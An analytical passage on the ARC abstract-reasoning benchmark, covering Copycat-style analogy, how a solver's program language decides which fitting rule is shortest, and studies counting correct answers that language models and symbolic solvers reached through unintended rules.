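This view of concepts comes from Mitchell's work with Douglas Hofstadter in the 1980s. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013), from Hofstadter's research group, describes analogy-making as recognising that two situations that look very different are the same if certain "slippages" are made. A slippage replaces one concept with a related one. Suppose abc changes to abd, and someone must do the same to iijjkk. A program that replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet gives iijjkl. Many people prefer iijjll, because they let "letter" slip to "group of letters".

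Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Mitchell, solved letter puzzles of this kind. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that Hofstadter and Mitchell modelled analogy-making as a form of abstract perception. As Copycat detects structure in the letters, it activates related concepts in a network, and activation can spread to neighbouring concepts. The active concepts then influence which structures small pieces of code look for next, so the program's description of the puzzle and its choice of concepts change together. FairlySymbolic also varies its parser along with its program, which gives it some freedom to redescribe a grid, but the meaning of each primitive stays fixed. When FairlySymbolic failed on puzzles in ConceptARC, its developers extended its concepts by adding the missing operations by hand.

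*ARCANA* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. In its ConceptSIR method, a language model proposes concepts, and the system turns them into code it can run and revise. The model's knowledge replaces Copycat's network, on the assumption that the model's concepts will slip as the context changes. *ARCANA* presents this as a loose, high-level analogy with Copycat. If the method works, its flexibility comes from the language model, so whether the system has real concepts depends largely on whether the language model has them.

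That question belongs to a wider dispute. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys researchers' disagreement about whether language models understand text, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast mental models based on statistical correlations with those based on causal mechanisms. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports their conclusion that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that machines may understand differently from people.

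A symbolic solver doesn't fit either side of that contrast well. Its rule is an explicit mechanism that anyone can inspect, and it doesn't rely on correlations in a huge body of text, but the rule applies only to coloured cells. Language models are almost the opposite, since their concepts cover nearly every subject but the basis of those concepts is hard to examine. A conclusion about whether language models understand therefore doesn't settle whether symbolic solvers do.

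Defenders of symbolic solvers can reply that understanding may be limited to one domain. A chess player can understand that a pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, even if she can't apply the idea to office politics. By the same standard, a solver could understand enclosure in grids without knowing anything about boxes or prisons.

Odouard and Mitchell suggest that a person's knowledge of chess isn't so isolated, because her understanding of physical barriers may help her grasp how the pieces move and why the knight is different. This is a plausible account of how people learn the game, but it doesn't show that someone who learned it another way would fail to understand it.

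Hofstadter and Mitchell need some version of the local reply themselves. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) notes that critics have long complained that Copycat works only in a toy domain. If a program must apply its concepts to tariffs and social rank before it understands anything, Copycat understands nothing either. Their case against primitives is stronger when it concerns flexibility within a domain. The objection is then that the marking procedure fails on a loop with a gap, even though that grid belongs to the same domain, not that the procedure lacks knowledge of boxes. A chess player who recognised a pin only when the pieces stood on particular squares would be inflexible in the same way.

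Better scores could answer this narrower criticism if the puzzles vary one concept in many ways and the designer doesn't add a new primitive after each failure. Odouard and Mitchell ran a small test of this kind on the 2020 contest's runner-up, which solved a puzzle about the topmost stripe but only 4 of 14 variations on "top" and "bottom". ARC puzzles are all grids, so no score on them could satisfy someone who insists that a real concept of "top" must also apply to companies.

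## Whether the shortest program is the intended rule

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The choice of language can change which rule is shortest, and so change the solver's answer. Anyone who claims that a solver understood a puzzle because it found the shortest program that fits must therefore say which language they are using.

### The same two rules in another language

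In the constructed example with rows of colour codes, the two demonstrations mapped (2,5,8) to 5 and (1,4,7) to 4. One rule that fits both returns the code in the middle position, and another returns the median code. In Language A, which has "middle" and "sort" as primitives, the middle-position rule was 4 bits shorter, which made it 16 times as probable.

Language B also uses 4 bits per symbol, but it has "median" as a primitive and no symbol for the middle of a row. To return the middle code, a program in language B has to take the length of the row, halve it and look up the code at that position. (Positions count from zero and "half" rounds down, so half of three is one, the second position.)

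| Rule | Program in language A | Length | Program in language B | Length | Answer for (3,6,9) | Answer for (6,3,9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle position | middle input | 8 bits | index input half length input | 20 bits | 6 | 3 |
| Median | middle sort input | 12 bits | median input | 8 bits | 6 | 6 |

The median rule is now 12 bits shorter, which makes it 2^12, or 4,096, times as probable. Both languages are plausible, since someone who works with images might well design A and someone who works with statistics might design B.

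The two rules give the same answer on the original test row, (3,6,9), but different answers on (6,3,9). If these are the only two programs considered, a solver using language A answers 3 with 94% confidence, and a solver using language B answers 6 with more than 99.9% confidence. Each has found the shortest program in its own language that fits the demonstrations, but at least one of them is wrong. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either answer.

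ARC's rules have always made some allowance for such cases. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the test, allowed three attempts at each grid, partly because a puzzle might be slightly ambiguous. Extra attempts let a solver score even when its shortest program produces the wrong grid, but that score doesn't support the claim that the shortest program is the right one.

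### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less than it seems. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Chaitin and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently proved what is now known as the invariance theorem. It concerns universal languages, such as Python, in which one can write any program that a computer can run. If K_P(x) is the length of the shortest program in language P that prints the data x, then for any two universal languages P and Q there is a constant c such that

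|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for all data x

The proof uses an interpreter, written in P, that runs programs written in Q. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest Q program for x gives a P program that prints x, so K_P(x) exceeds K_Q(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on the length of the data.

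This result is powerful for large bodies of data. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* (2000) relies on it in linguistics, where the data are a whole language and the "program" is a grammar with its vocabulary. The paper also quotes Herbert Simon's remark that the complexity of a structure depends critically on how we describe it. The remark is compatible with the theorem because the theorem's limit on the effect of the description language can be large.

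The constant c is large for ARC. An interpreter normally takes at least a few hundred bits, while the programs in the table take between 8 and 20. When c is larger than the programs' lengths, the theorem allows any ranking of the programs by length. Languages A and B are too small to be universal, but they show the same effect on a small scale. Moving from A to B makes one rule 12 bits longer and the other 4 bits shorter, and this 16-bit shift changes the odds between them by a factor of 65,536. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Grünwald accepts that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

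The theorem gives stronger support to the claim that a solver has found some pattern. In the earlier example, a 60-bit program replaced nearly 1,000 bits of grids. If a change of language made the program 100 bits longer, it would still save more than 800 bits. But if one fitting program is only 4 bits shorter than another, a change of that size could reverse their order. Program length can therefore make it almost certain that the demonstrations have a pattern while giving little reason to choose one fitting rule over another.

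More demonstrations help only if the rules give different outputs for them. A thousand more rows in ascending order would not change the odds in either language, because both programs would fit every row. Suppose the author meant the median and added the demonstration that (6,3,9) gives 6. If a correction takes 4 bits, the total for "middle input" in language A rises to 12 bits, equal to the median rule's, and a second such row would put the median rule ahead. In language B, if the author meant the middle position, it would take four rows that distinguish the rules to overcome the 12-bit lead. A solver that requires an exact fit, as FairlySymbolic does, needs only one such row, but the author has to supply it, and the original ARC puzzles average 3.3 demonstrations.

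Statisticians usually deal with the problem by giving up universal languages. Grünwald explains that they use what they know about the subject to choose a more limited way of describing the data, such as polynomials for points on a graph. They can then compute the shortest description, but some regular data no longer compress. An ARC solver's program language is also a limited description method, so its designer has to know something about the puzzles.

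### Grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) describes a more general form of the problem. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if someone examines it before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colors for emeralds examined later.

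Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. He added "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

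One can build the same problem into a puzzle. Suppose a shape slides to the right in every demonstration, and the demonstration grids are at most 10 cells wide, but the test grid is 15 cells wide. At 4 bits a symbol, the program "right input" takes 8 bits. A rival program, "if small input right input left input", slides the shape right in small grids and left in large ones. It takes 28 bits, so the ordinary rule is about a million times as probable.

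A different language could have the primitives "reft", which slides a shape right in small grids and left in large ones, and "light", which does the opposite. The program "reft input" takes 8 bits, while a program that always slides the shape right, "if small input reft input light input", takes 28. The odds are again about a million to one, but now in favour of the shape going left in the test grid.

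Nobody would design a solver around "reft". Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in successful predictions, which he called entrenchment. Counting symbols doesn't capture that history. Description length is measured in a given language, so it can't explain why one language is better than another.

Choosing between the middle position and the median is in one respect harder than the grue problem. A designer can avoid "reft" by excluding bizarre primitives, but "middle" and "median" are both ordinary concepts, so common sense doesn't show which should have the shorter encoding.

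A designer also can't make every rule short. Language A has only 256 two-symbol programs, so it can give 8-bit descriptions to at most 256 rules. A blog post, *Solomonoff Prior and the Inductive Limits of Deep Learning*, makes a related argument about ARC, using the example of a grid that contains one red rectangle. Depending on the puzzle, the right output could be the number of objects, the rectangle's colour, its width or its distance from an edge. "A red rectangle" is a good short description for a puzzle about colour, but it is useless for one about distance because it leaves out the position. The post concludes that two ARC puzzles may require assumptions with nothing in common. This is less of a problem in practice because puzzle authors don't pick rules at random from all possible rules.

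### The language of core knowledge

ARC's authors try to build every rule from core knowledge, and this gives the compression view its best reply. Chollet lists what the puzzles assume:

- Objects hold together, persist when noise or another object covers them, and affect each other by contact.
- Some changes make sense as the pursuit of a goal.
- Quantities go up to about ten, and a solver can count, compare, sort, add and subtract them.
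- Geometry includes lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside.

Chollet suggests that anyone building a solver start by writing these concepts into a program language, and he thinks doing this well is critical to progress in AI generally. If a puzzle's author builds a rule from a few of these concepts, and the solver measures program length in the same concepts, the intended rule should be among the shortest that fit.

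This settles some cases. No concept on the list makes "reft" a natural primitive. The puzzle with rows of colour codes also has a clear answer, because the list doesn't include any order among colours. People looking at the grid would see a middle cell, but wouldn't see yellow as "larger" than red. Language B is therefore a poor language for that puzzle, and a solver should choose the middle-position rule.

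But suppose that the numbers are the heights of three bars, and that the output is a copy of one of them. In both demonstrations the bars get taller from left to right, so the puzzle's author may have meant the bar in the middle or the bar of medium height. Both rules use core knowledge, since position belongs to geometry and Chollet's list includes sorting objects by size. With bars of heights 6, 3 and 9, the two rules again give different answers. The list supplies the concepts for a language but not their lengths in bits, so someone still has to decide which concepts get short codes. The same difficulty arose for BEN in the puzzle where the largest object was also the highest, and it chose size only because of a reduction in code length that Duifs had designed.

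Chollet mentions simplicity as one way to choose among candidate programs and likelihood, which the solver could learn from earlier solutions, as another. But he doesn't expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well to the test, even when the programs are written in a core-knowledge language.

Chollet's doubt is connected with what he wants a test to measure. He proposes, for example, training a system on a video game and testing it on variants chosen so that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly does not play them perfectly. He thinks such variants make generalisation difficult, and he wants to discard tests that lack this difficulty. By that standard, a puzzle that the shortest fitting program always solves is a poor test, so a puzzle author who follows Chollet has a reason to choose a test grid that requires a little more than the demonstrations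 do.

FairlySymbolic's results suggest that assuming the shortest program is the intended rule often works but is far from reliable. It prefers the simplest program it finds that fits a puzzle's examples, yet it fitted the examples in many more evaluation puzzles than it solved. That gap doesn't show how many failures come from the language the programs are written in, because the search may also have missed a shorter program.

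### Evolution as a language designer

Defenders of compression can also explain why people have a suitable description language. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that natural selection accounts for it, because creatures whose innate sense of similarity led them to false expectations tended to die before reproducing. On this view, selection favored description languages in which true regularities can be written as short programs.

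For the ordinary world, this is a good answer to Goodman. It also avoids the difficulty of small samples, because the language has been tested over millions of years, even if each problem has only three examples.

It is less helpful for ARC, where people make up the rules. Primitives such as "object" and "contact" work because the people who write the puzzles think in those terms too. A solver with human-like primitives is therefore good at predicting what a person would have meant. That ability is useful, and one could reasonably say that understanding a puzzle includes understanding what its author had in mind. But it makes the solver less like Kepler, because the planets' orbits didn't depend on what he found simple.

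Chollet also acknowledges that the exact nature of innate human knowledge is an open question, and that ARC may not capture it correctly. A designer who writes a language based on core knowledge therefore relies on a hypothesis about people as well as one about the puzzles.

### What a change of language does to the scores

For a symbolic system, the most direct evidence is FairlySymbolic's gain on ARC-AGI-1 after its developers added primitives. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) provide a comparison for neural networks in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained a small language model to write Python programs for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For each of 100 training puzzles, they wrote by hand a solution, an English description and a program for generating new inputs. They also built a shared library of routines for tasks such as detecting symmetry and extracting objects.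 Other language models then recombined this material into many new puzzles with solutions.

The quality of the new training puzzles made a considerable difference. The trained model solved 11.07% of the public evaluation puzzles when GPT-4o-mini wrote the training puzzles' English descriptions, and 18.78% when the stronger GPT-4 wrote them. In both cases the model wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle in the same programming language, so the improvement came from training that changed which programs it was likely to write.

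This too effectively changes the language, because a network trained on solutions that people would find natural assigns such solutions high probabilities, and a solution with a high probability has a short code even if its Python text is long.

Li and colleagues had no separate preference for short programs. They picked at random among the sampled programs that reproduced the demonstrations, and only about 9% of these got the test wrong. A majority vote among each puzzle's fitting programs would have avoided about half of those errors. The 9% figure counts programs, not puzzles, so easy puzzles with many fitting programs count for more. Still, it suggests that a good sense of which programs are likely can often identify the intended rule, a role the compression view gives to shortness.

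Li and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on the same puzzles to output grids directly. The two versions mostly solved different puzzles, even when the training was repeated from different random starting points. The version that wrote programs was better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while the other was better at what the researchers call fuzzier perceptual concepts. One plausible explanation is that some rules that look simple are long and awkward to write in Python. The study tested only neural networks, so its percentages don't apply to symbolic search. But symbolic solvers probably also have difficulty with perceptual concepts, since they have to express every concept in code.

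### Who deserves the credit

If a solver's success depends largely on the choice of language, part of the credit for a solution should go to whoever chose the language. With "median" as a primitive, a solver can find the median rule among 256 two-symbol programs. Without it, a solver using language A has to search 4,096 three-symbol programs, and even after finding the rule it selects another one. Adding "median" makes the rule both easier to find and more likely to be selected.

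Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its products. When researchers build a program that plays chess well, he says, the intelligence is theirs and the program is its product. With enough built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system any level of skill without making it intelligent. In an ARC solver, he would look for intelligence in the part that produces programs and treat each finished program as an unintelligent product.

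But Chollet wants solvers to start with some knowledge. He thinks one can compare two systems' intelligence fairly only if they begin with similar knowledge, and he recommends core knowledge for systems meant to be human-like. On this account, core-knowledge primitives don't count against a solver, but knowledge its designers gained by studying ARC does. If two systems reach the same skill from the same experience, Chollet regards the one with less built-in knowledge as more intelligent.

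In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. FairlySymbolic's developers and Duéñez-Guzmán's team both chose their operations by studying existing puzzles. Most of these operations probably express core knowledge, but the designers used the puzzles to decide which parts of it to include and make expressible in short programs. The hidden test sets prevent a designer from writing in the answers, but a designer can still learn what sort of rule ARC's creators like.

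A solver would deserve more credit if it worked out its own primitives. Chollet's sketch of an ideal solver allows for this, since the solver reuses parts of programs that helped with earlier puzzles. We can use description length to calculate when a new primitive is worthwhile. In language A, defining "median" as "middle sort" takes three symbols, or 12 bits, if the language has an unused symbol. Each later use saves 4 bits, so three uses offset the length of the definition, and the fourth gives a net saving.

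With the new primitive, "median input" and "middle input" both take 8 bits, so the solver no longer prefers the middle position. Learning from other puzzles has corrected the bias its designer gave it. The invariance theorem also becomes more relevant, because a thousand puzzles provide much more data than one. But the solver still needs a first language, and the answer to a single puzzle can still depend on it.

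Some neural systems have moved partway in this direction. *ARC Prize 2025* describes SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, which trains a language model on the records of its own program searches. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-built program language or a set of ready-made solutions. SOAR therefore doesn't need anyone to design a language for ARC, but its language model had already learned from code that people wrote, so the kinds of programs it tends to write still have a human source.

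A designer may need to give the system only modest help. Li and colleagues found that adding more hand-written programs soon stopped improving their results, while generating more puzzles from the existing programs continued to help. They conjecture that each hand-written program introduces a few core concepts, and that enough programs together cover essentially all the important ones. If they are right, the designer supplies a limited stock of concepts, and the system has to do the rest by combining them.

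Denying a solver all credit only because someone else supplied its primitives would be inconsistent, since people did not invent most of their basic concepts either. A better reason to give the designer some of the credit is that many solvers need the designer again whenever their primitives prove inadequate. FairlySymbolic deserves credit for combining "largest", "touching" and "move" in ways that nobody wrote down for it, but when it needed a new concept, its developers had to supply it.

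## Correct answers produced by the wrong rule

In the example with rows of colour codes, a program that returns the median gets the test row (3,6,9) right even if the puzzle's author meant the middle position. ARC scores this as a success. To find out how often real solvers succeed this way, researchers have to examine the solvers' rules as well as their output grids.

The distinction between performance and competence comes from cognitive science. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965 and adds that good performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a child who knows that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that knowledge only because she misunderstands the question.

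### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of mismatch. They used the 480 tasks in ConceptARC, which has 160 puzzles with three test grids each. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which are language models, not symbolic systems.

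The models had one attempt at each task and had to return a rule in English along with the output grid. In the main comparison they received the grids as tables of digits and could run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, whose participants saw the puzzles as pictures, drew the output grid and wrote down their rule.

Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect ones, where incorrect rules are those that fail on the demonstrations. One team member labelled each rule and a second reviewed the label. To check the labels, four annotators independently sorted the same 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a Cohen's kappa (which discounts chance agreement) of 0.70. Given this level of disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two solvers means little.

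### The middle colour, and the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell with the colour in the middle of the row. One human participant wrote exactly that, and o3 gave the same rule in terms of positions in a list. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and produced the correct test grid. Gemini gave a very similar rule and also got the grid right.

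If a row contains three different codes, Claude's rule returns the median, so the ambiguity in the constructed example also affects real solvers. A preference for short programs would probably have helped Claude, because its rule is much longer than "return the middle colour" in English and would be in most programming languages too.

In another puzzle, each grid contains several objects, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. Claude found this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, put the lower colour number first when two sizes were equal, and remove the first two. This rule fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong test grid, and its tie-break depends on the arbitrary numbers the puzzle's designers gave the colours. The rule from o3 was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit every demonstration.

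In the first puzzle, o3 gave the intended rule and Claude gave an unintended one. In the second, Claude gave the intended rule and o3 gave an incorrect one. A model's rule for a single puzzle can also change between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 tasks, only 54% to 56% of the tasks received the same label in all three runs, although the overall rates were stable. The results therefore show how often a model gives unintended rules, but not that it has a settled way of interpreting a particular puzzle.

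### How many correct answers had the wrong rule

The last four columns of the table divide up each solver's correct grids according to the rule that came with them.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Digits | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Digits | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
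| Claude Sonnet 4 | Digits | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | Pictures | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Between 27% and 28% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for the human participants. By score alone, o3 did slightly better than the humans.

For program induction, unintended rules matter more than incorrect ones. Running the program on the demonstrations would expose an incorrect rule, but an unintended rule fits them. Among correct answers whose rule fitted the demonstrations, the rule was unintended in about 22% of cases for o3, 21% for Gemini, 11% for Claude and 4% for people.

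Unintended rules were even more common among o3's wrong answers, at 52.1%. Across right and wrong answers, o3 gave about 137 unintended rules, and about 76 of those (55%) came with the correct grid. Gemini's share was almost the same. On these puzzles, checking the test grid therefore exposed an unintended rule a little less than half the time.

Some unintended rules would pass several test grids. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. A partly covered shape has missing cells, so this rule works for the demonstrations and would also have worked for the puzzle's other test grids. But a shape can also have a low density because it is an outline or has holes. In puzzles about stacked shapes, 71% of the models'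 rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts.

### The opposite result with pictures

When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores fell sharply. With Python available, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. They stated the intended rule more often, o3 in 40.0% of the tasks, Claude in 14.4% and Gemini in 23.5%. The models could find the rule and still draw the wrong answer because they often misjudged the size of a grid, misplaced an object slightly or confused two colours.

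The table's percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule in about 57% of the tasks when it worked from digits. When it worked from pictures instead, its grid accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of tasks where it stated the intended rule fell by only 17 points. Grid accuracy therefore overestimated its grasp of the concepts with digits and underestimated it with pictures.

This also makes it less likely that the labelling was simply biased against machines, since it gave the models credit that the official scoring did not.

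### How much weight the figures can bear

The human figure is the least certain. For 18.8% of their correct answers, participants gave no rule or one too vague to classify. If those answers were like the rest, about 9% of people's correct answers came from an unintended or incorrect rule. If all of them came from such rules, the figure would be 26%, nearly the same as for o3. There is no evidence that most of them did, but the data can't rule it out. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so it's unknown how often people found the right rule but made a mistake in drawing the answer.

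People also worked from pictures, while the models received digits. People looking at coloured squares can't use the order of the colour codes, but they might well do so if they had to work from a table of digits. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this.

A model may not have used the rule it states. For every model, the stated rule matched the grid that came with it in over 90% of cases. This suggests that the models usually used their stated rules when their answers were wrong, but it can't show which rule they used when their answers were right, because the intended and unintended rules then produce the same grid.

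The three models are also old. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and the result is hard to guess. Without Python, giving o3 more time to reason raised its number of correct grids from about 328 to 370, but its number of intended rules only from about 257 to 262. With Python, more reasoning raised the number of intended rules from about 230 to 275. Each setting had only one run, so part of the difference may be chance.

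In a preliminary check, Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the ARC puzzles themselves. They changed only the ten digits, replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the model's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. They infer that training on ARC puzzles has made such models depend on the usual digits. That may be right, but rows of punctuation might also be harder for a language model to parse as a grid. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would have been a cleaner test, because the input would still have been digits.

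### Moving the goalposts

One can object that critics are raising the standard by asking for the right reasons now that machines produce the right grids. ARC has scored only grids since 2019. Some researchers have also asked human test-takers for their rules, but the score does not depend on them.

A deeper objection is that every unintended rule in the study fitted all the evidence the solver had. The demonstrations in the middle-colour puzzle don't rule out Claude's reading, and the intended rule is "correct" only because a person chose it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not competent because it differs from a human one. A defender of the models could add that they received digits and no picture, so the order of the digits was a real feature of their input and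 it would be odd to blame them for reasoning about numbers.

We may also overestimate people in such comparisons. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. The human participants got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong, and some of their correct answers were also based on wrong rules.

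Beger and colleagues accept part of this. They call the unintended rules a mismatch with the concepts the puzzles were built around, not wrong, and they agree that non-human reasoning can be an advantage, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They object to the claim, which people have based on high ARC scores, that AI models reason with humanlike abstractions, and their study shows that the scores don't establish this. They also point out that a system needs to share people's abstractions to generalise as people expect and explain itself to them. They support separating performance from competence by citing, among other works, an article by Millière and Rathkopf, whose other main complaint is that evaluators overlook side obstacles that keep a competent model from performing well, as the results with pictures illustrate.

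The reply answers the charge of moving the goalposts, because Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", before any machine did well on it. It is less effective against the charge of chauvinism. The study shows that the models often gave a rule without the human concept, but whether they understood the puzzle in some other way depends on what understanding is. On the compression view, Claude's rule about rare values shows some understanding of the demonstrations because it captures a real regularity in them. On the mental-model view, it also matters what the regularity belongs to, which here is the numbering of the colours.

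How competent o3 looks also depends on whether competence means being able to find the intended rule or reliably choosing it. Across all the settings where it worked from digits, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks. It could evidently form most of the concepts but did not reliably choose them over other patterns that fit, which is a smaller failing than having no concept of "middle" or "top".

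### What people get wrong

People also take shortcuts, but usually of a different kind. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from a group of more than 1,700 participants. For each wrong grid, a language model suggested small changes to a program that solves the puzzle. The researchers kept a changed program only if its output matched the wrong grid, allowing up to two cells to differ on all but the smallest grids. They found at least one such program for 49% of the wrong answers, excluding slips and blank or copied grids.

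They then ran these programs on the demonstrations the participants had seen. Only 1.7% of the human errors they could explain matched a program that reproduced every demonstration, and another 20.9% matched programs that reproduced some of them. In one puzzle, the rule is to turn the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape, which works for the first two demonstrations and fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a good-enough rule before checking it against every demonstration.

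They did the same for two language models on 56 puzzles that people and every model setting had made errors on. For Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two, 6.7% of the explained errors came from programs that fitted every demonstration and 40.0% from programs that fitted some. For GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning, the weakest setting, the shares were 3.0% and 20.2%. The better solver's explained errors thus came more often from rules that the demonstrations allowed.

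Even 6.7% is far below the 52.1% that Beger and colleagues reported for o3's wrong answers. Part of the gap must come from the methods. LeGris and colleagues could change lines of a correct program but not add any, so they would tend to miss rules more elaborate than the intended one, such as Claude's rule about rare values. They also had no program for about half of the errors. For both reasons, their percentages for full fits are probably too low. Because they looked only at wrong answers, they also can't estimate how often people or models reach a correct answer with the wrong rule.

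Their results point to a difference between people and program induction. A symbolic solver that requires an exact fit would have rejected the rightmost-shape program at the third demonstration, so it can't make this very common human mistake. It typically errs by finding a program that passes every available check but isn't the intended rule.

### Programs that fit every demonstration and fail the test

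With a symbolic solver, there is no doubt about which rule produced the answer, because the program is the rule. Researchers can also count its false fits without having to judge how a rule is worded, by checking whether each program that reproduces the demonstrations also gives the correct output for the test grid.

The best-known count comes from a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who used a neural system to write Python programs. Of the programs that fit the examples, 9% failed the test. The share of puzzles solved still rose almost steadily as the number of programs grew, even though each additional program was another chance of an accidental fit.

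Newer counts exist for purely symbolic solvers. *MADIL* (2025) describes a later version of Ferré's solver, which still uses description length to guide its search. These counts are per puzzle, whereas the 9% is a share of programs.

| Solver | ARC puzzles | Fitted every demonstration | Of those, right on the test | Of those, wrong on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferré, 2023 | Version 1, training | 102 | 94 | 8% |
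| Ferré, 2023 | Version 1, evaluation | 32 | 23 | 28% |
| *MADIL*, 2025 | Version 1, evaluation | 69 | 57 | 17% |
| FairlySymbolic, 2026 | Version 1, evaluation | 164 | at most 110 | at least 33% |
| FairlySymbolic, 2026 | Version 2, evaluation | 10 | at most 3 | at least 70% |

False fits are clearly more common on harder puzzles. FairlySymbolic fitted more than twice as many puzzles as MADIL, and the additional ones were probably harder, so the table doesn't show that FairlySymbolic is worse at choosing programs than the other two.

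According to Ferré, a false fit typically occurs because every demonstration contains a single object while the test grid contains several, or because the demonstrations share a feature unrelated to the rule. MADIL avoids some of these cases by discarding any program that can't parse the test input. This is legitimate because a person taking the test can also see that input, but it means the 17% result already reflects some use of the test input.

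### Right answers from symbolic solvers

The table counts only the unintended rules that the test exposed. The solvers may also have used unintended rules on puzzles they got right. On ConceptARC, slightly more of o3's unintended rules passed the test than failed it, but there is no reason to assume the same ratio for a symbolic solver. For instance, a solver whose program language can't compare colour codes can't make Gemini's mistake with the tie-break.

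Nobody appears to have sorted a symbolic solver's programs into intended and unintended ones, but there are scattered cases of unintended ones. MADIL solved two evaluation puzzles with a program that reproduced only one of the two demonstrations, so 2 of its 59 fully correct answers came from a rule that was incorrect by the standard of the ConceptARC study. In another puzzle, the background could have been any colour, but it was black in every demonstration, and the solver made black part of its description of the input. The test grid also had a black background, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. A final step in MADIL removes such conditions whenever the program predicts just as well without them.

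Ferré came closest to a systematic comparison by checking his solver's programs against descriptions that people had written for the same puzzles. In most cases, both referred to the same objects. But the solver had no concept of "next to" or "on top", and it sometimes compensated by using its three permitted attempts. It also had no concept of the most common colour. Its preference for short descriptions led it to select the largest object instead, which gave the same answer. Ferré didn't report how many correct answers the solver reached without the concept a person would have used.

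Correct answers produced by unintended rules would be hard to count, because whether a rule is labelled intended may depend on whether a designer has named the procedure it uses. In a ConceptARC puzzle about "inside" and "outside", Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this rule as unintended because it traces connections between neighbouring cells without referring to containment. But a symbolic solver's primitive for "inside" can be a marking procedure that works the same way. If a program used that procedure under the name "inside", a reader would probably label the rule intended.

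One could avoid the problem by ignoring the wording and checking whether the solver's program gives the same output as the intended one on every possible grid. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to program induction outside ARC, in tasks such as rearranging tables. Each task began with two examples and a collection of programs that fitted both, including the intended one. Two earlier methods narrowed the collection by asking for the correct output on further inputs. They stopped when the remaining programs agreed on every input in a fixed set, which averaged 75 inputs for tables and 375 for a second kind of structured data, and then returned one of those programs at random.

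Barnaby and colleagues checked the results by hand and found that each method had missed the intended program in just under a quarter of the tasks. Most of the failures were programs that matched the intended one on every input in the set but differed elsewhere. An ARC puzzle usually has only one or two test grids. These can't do much to separate the intended program from others that behave almost identically, even if the puzzle's designer chose them more carefully than a random sample.

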